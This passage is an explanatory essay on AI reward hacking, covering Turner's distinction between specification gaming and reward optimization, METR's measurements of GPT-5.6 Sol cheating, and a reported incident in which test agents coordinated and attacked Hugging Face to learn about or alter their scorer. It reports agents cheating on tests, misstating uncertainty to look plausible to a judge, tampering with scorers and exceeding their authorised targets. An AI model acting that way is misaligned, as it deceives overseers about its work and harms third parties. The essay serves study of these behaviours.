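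A robot that scans in the depot might be pursuing either reward or scans. Turner therefore distinguishes two behaviors that people call *reward hacking*. In *specification gaming*, the agent finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. In *reward optimization*, the agent tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it. He considers nearly all reward hacking observed so far to be specification gaming.

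As evidence, TurnTrout cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead the language model Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his account, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. He would predict a low rate, but a model that pursued reward but rarely came up with this way to get it would produce one too. Policy-gradient training gives such a rare action little reinforcement at first, and much more if it becomes common.

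A model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motive. Turner gives four explanations for a model writing that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

### Passing without doing the task

Cheating is now common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. The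 model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how those runs are treated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The middle interval is so wide because leaving the runs out removes all the data for several long tasks. Still, the first figure, which estimates how well the model does what the testers wanted, differs by a factor of more than 20 from the last, which estimates how well it obtains a pass. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions because of the review.

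Similar conduct appears in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the newsletter Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks, deceived their operators or both, and 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent accidentally saw the right answer, then overstated its uncertainty so that its answer wouldn't look implausibly good. That agent was managing how its work would look to a judge, which goes beyond taking shortcuts. The incidents show that such conduct occurs, but the 16% figure is more useful for judging how often.

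### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' messages and reasoning, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings.

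Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Within hours, they could produce the answers the test required without doing the tasks. They held back because they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent days working on ways to deceive or alter the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check of that record, and the scorer would have passed them immediately.

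Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack was aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Other AI agents assigned these labels. The investigators had no time to check them carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

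The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Recognising this very rarely stopped them. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that their attempts to falsify records targeted the automated scorer.

The CoinRun agents ran to the right regardless of the reward. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, formed a belief about how the scorer would judge them, partly by reading a paper about the test, and changed their plans to fit that belief. Their behavior is stronger evidence than the CoinRun result that a trained system can pursue a passing score, but it isn't evidence that they followed the actual reward signal, because the check that most concerned them didn't exist.

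Some of their behaviour doesn't fit the pursuit of a score either. Several agents risked or gave up their own tasks to get information for the others. Many also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, but it already believed that the scorer would fail it. It reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so by its own estimate it may have had nothing to lose.

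It is also unclear how new the behaviour was. OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards, but the investigators were not asked to examine this. If training had rewarded cooperation or attempts to fool scorers, the agents may partly have been repeating what had worked before.

METR draws some reassurance from misconduct this visible. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR argues that if OpenAI can detect and report open cheating, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR also warns that it might worry more about a later model that cheated much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in observed cheating would thus be ambiguous unless we also knew how the developer had caused it.

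Turner has proposed a test that could count against his view. It requires a published system that, given a clear choice, takes reward without finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and its behaviour must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward. The Hugging Face agents come closer than any earlier case here, because many of them tried to tamper with the scorer. But those with impossible tasks could not finish them, so they never faced the choice that the test requires.

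We also don't know what in their training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR is calling for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such conduct and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
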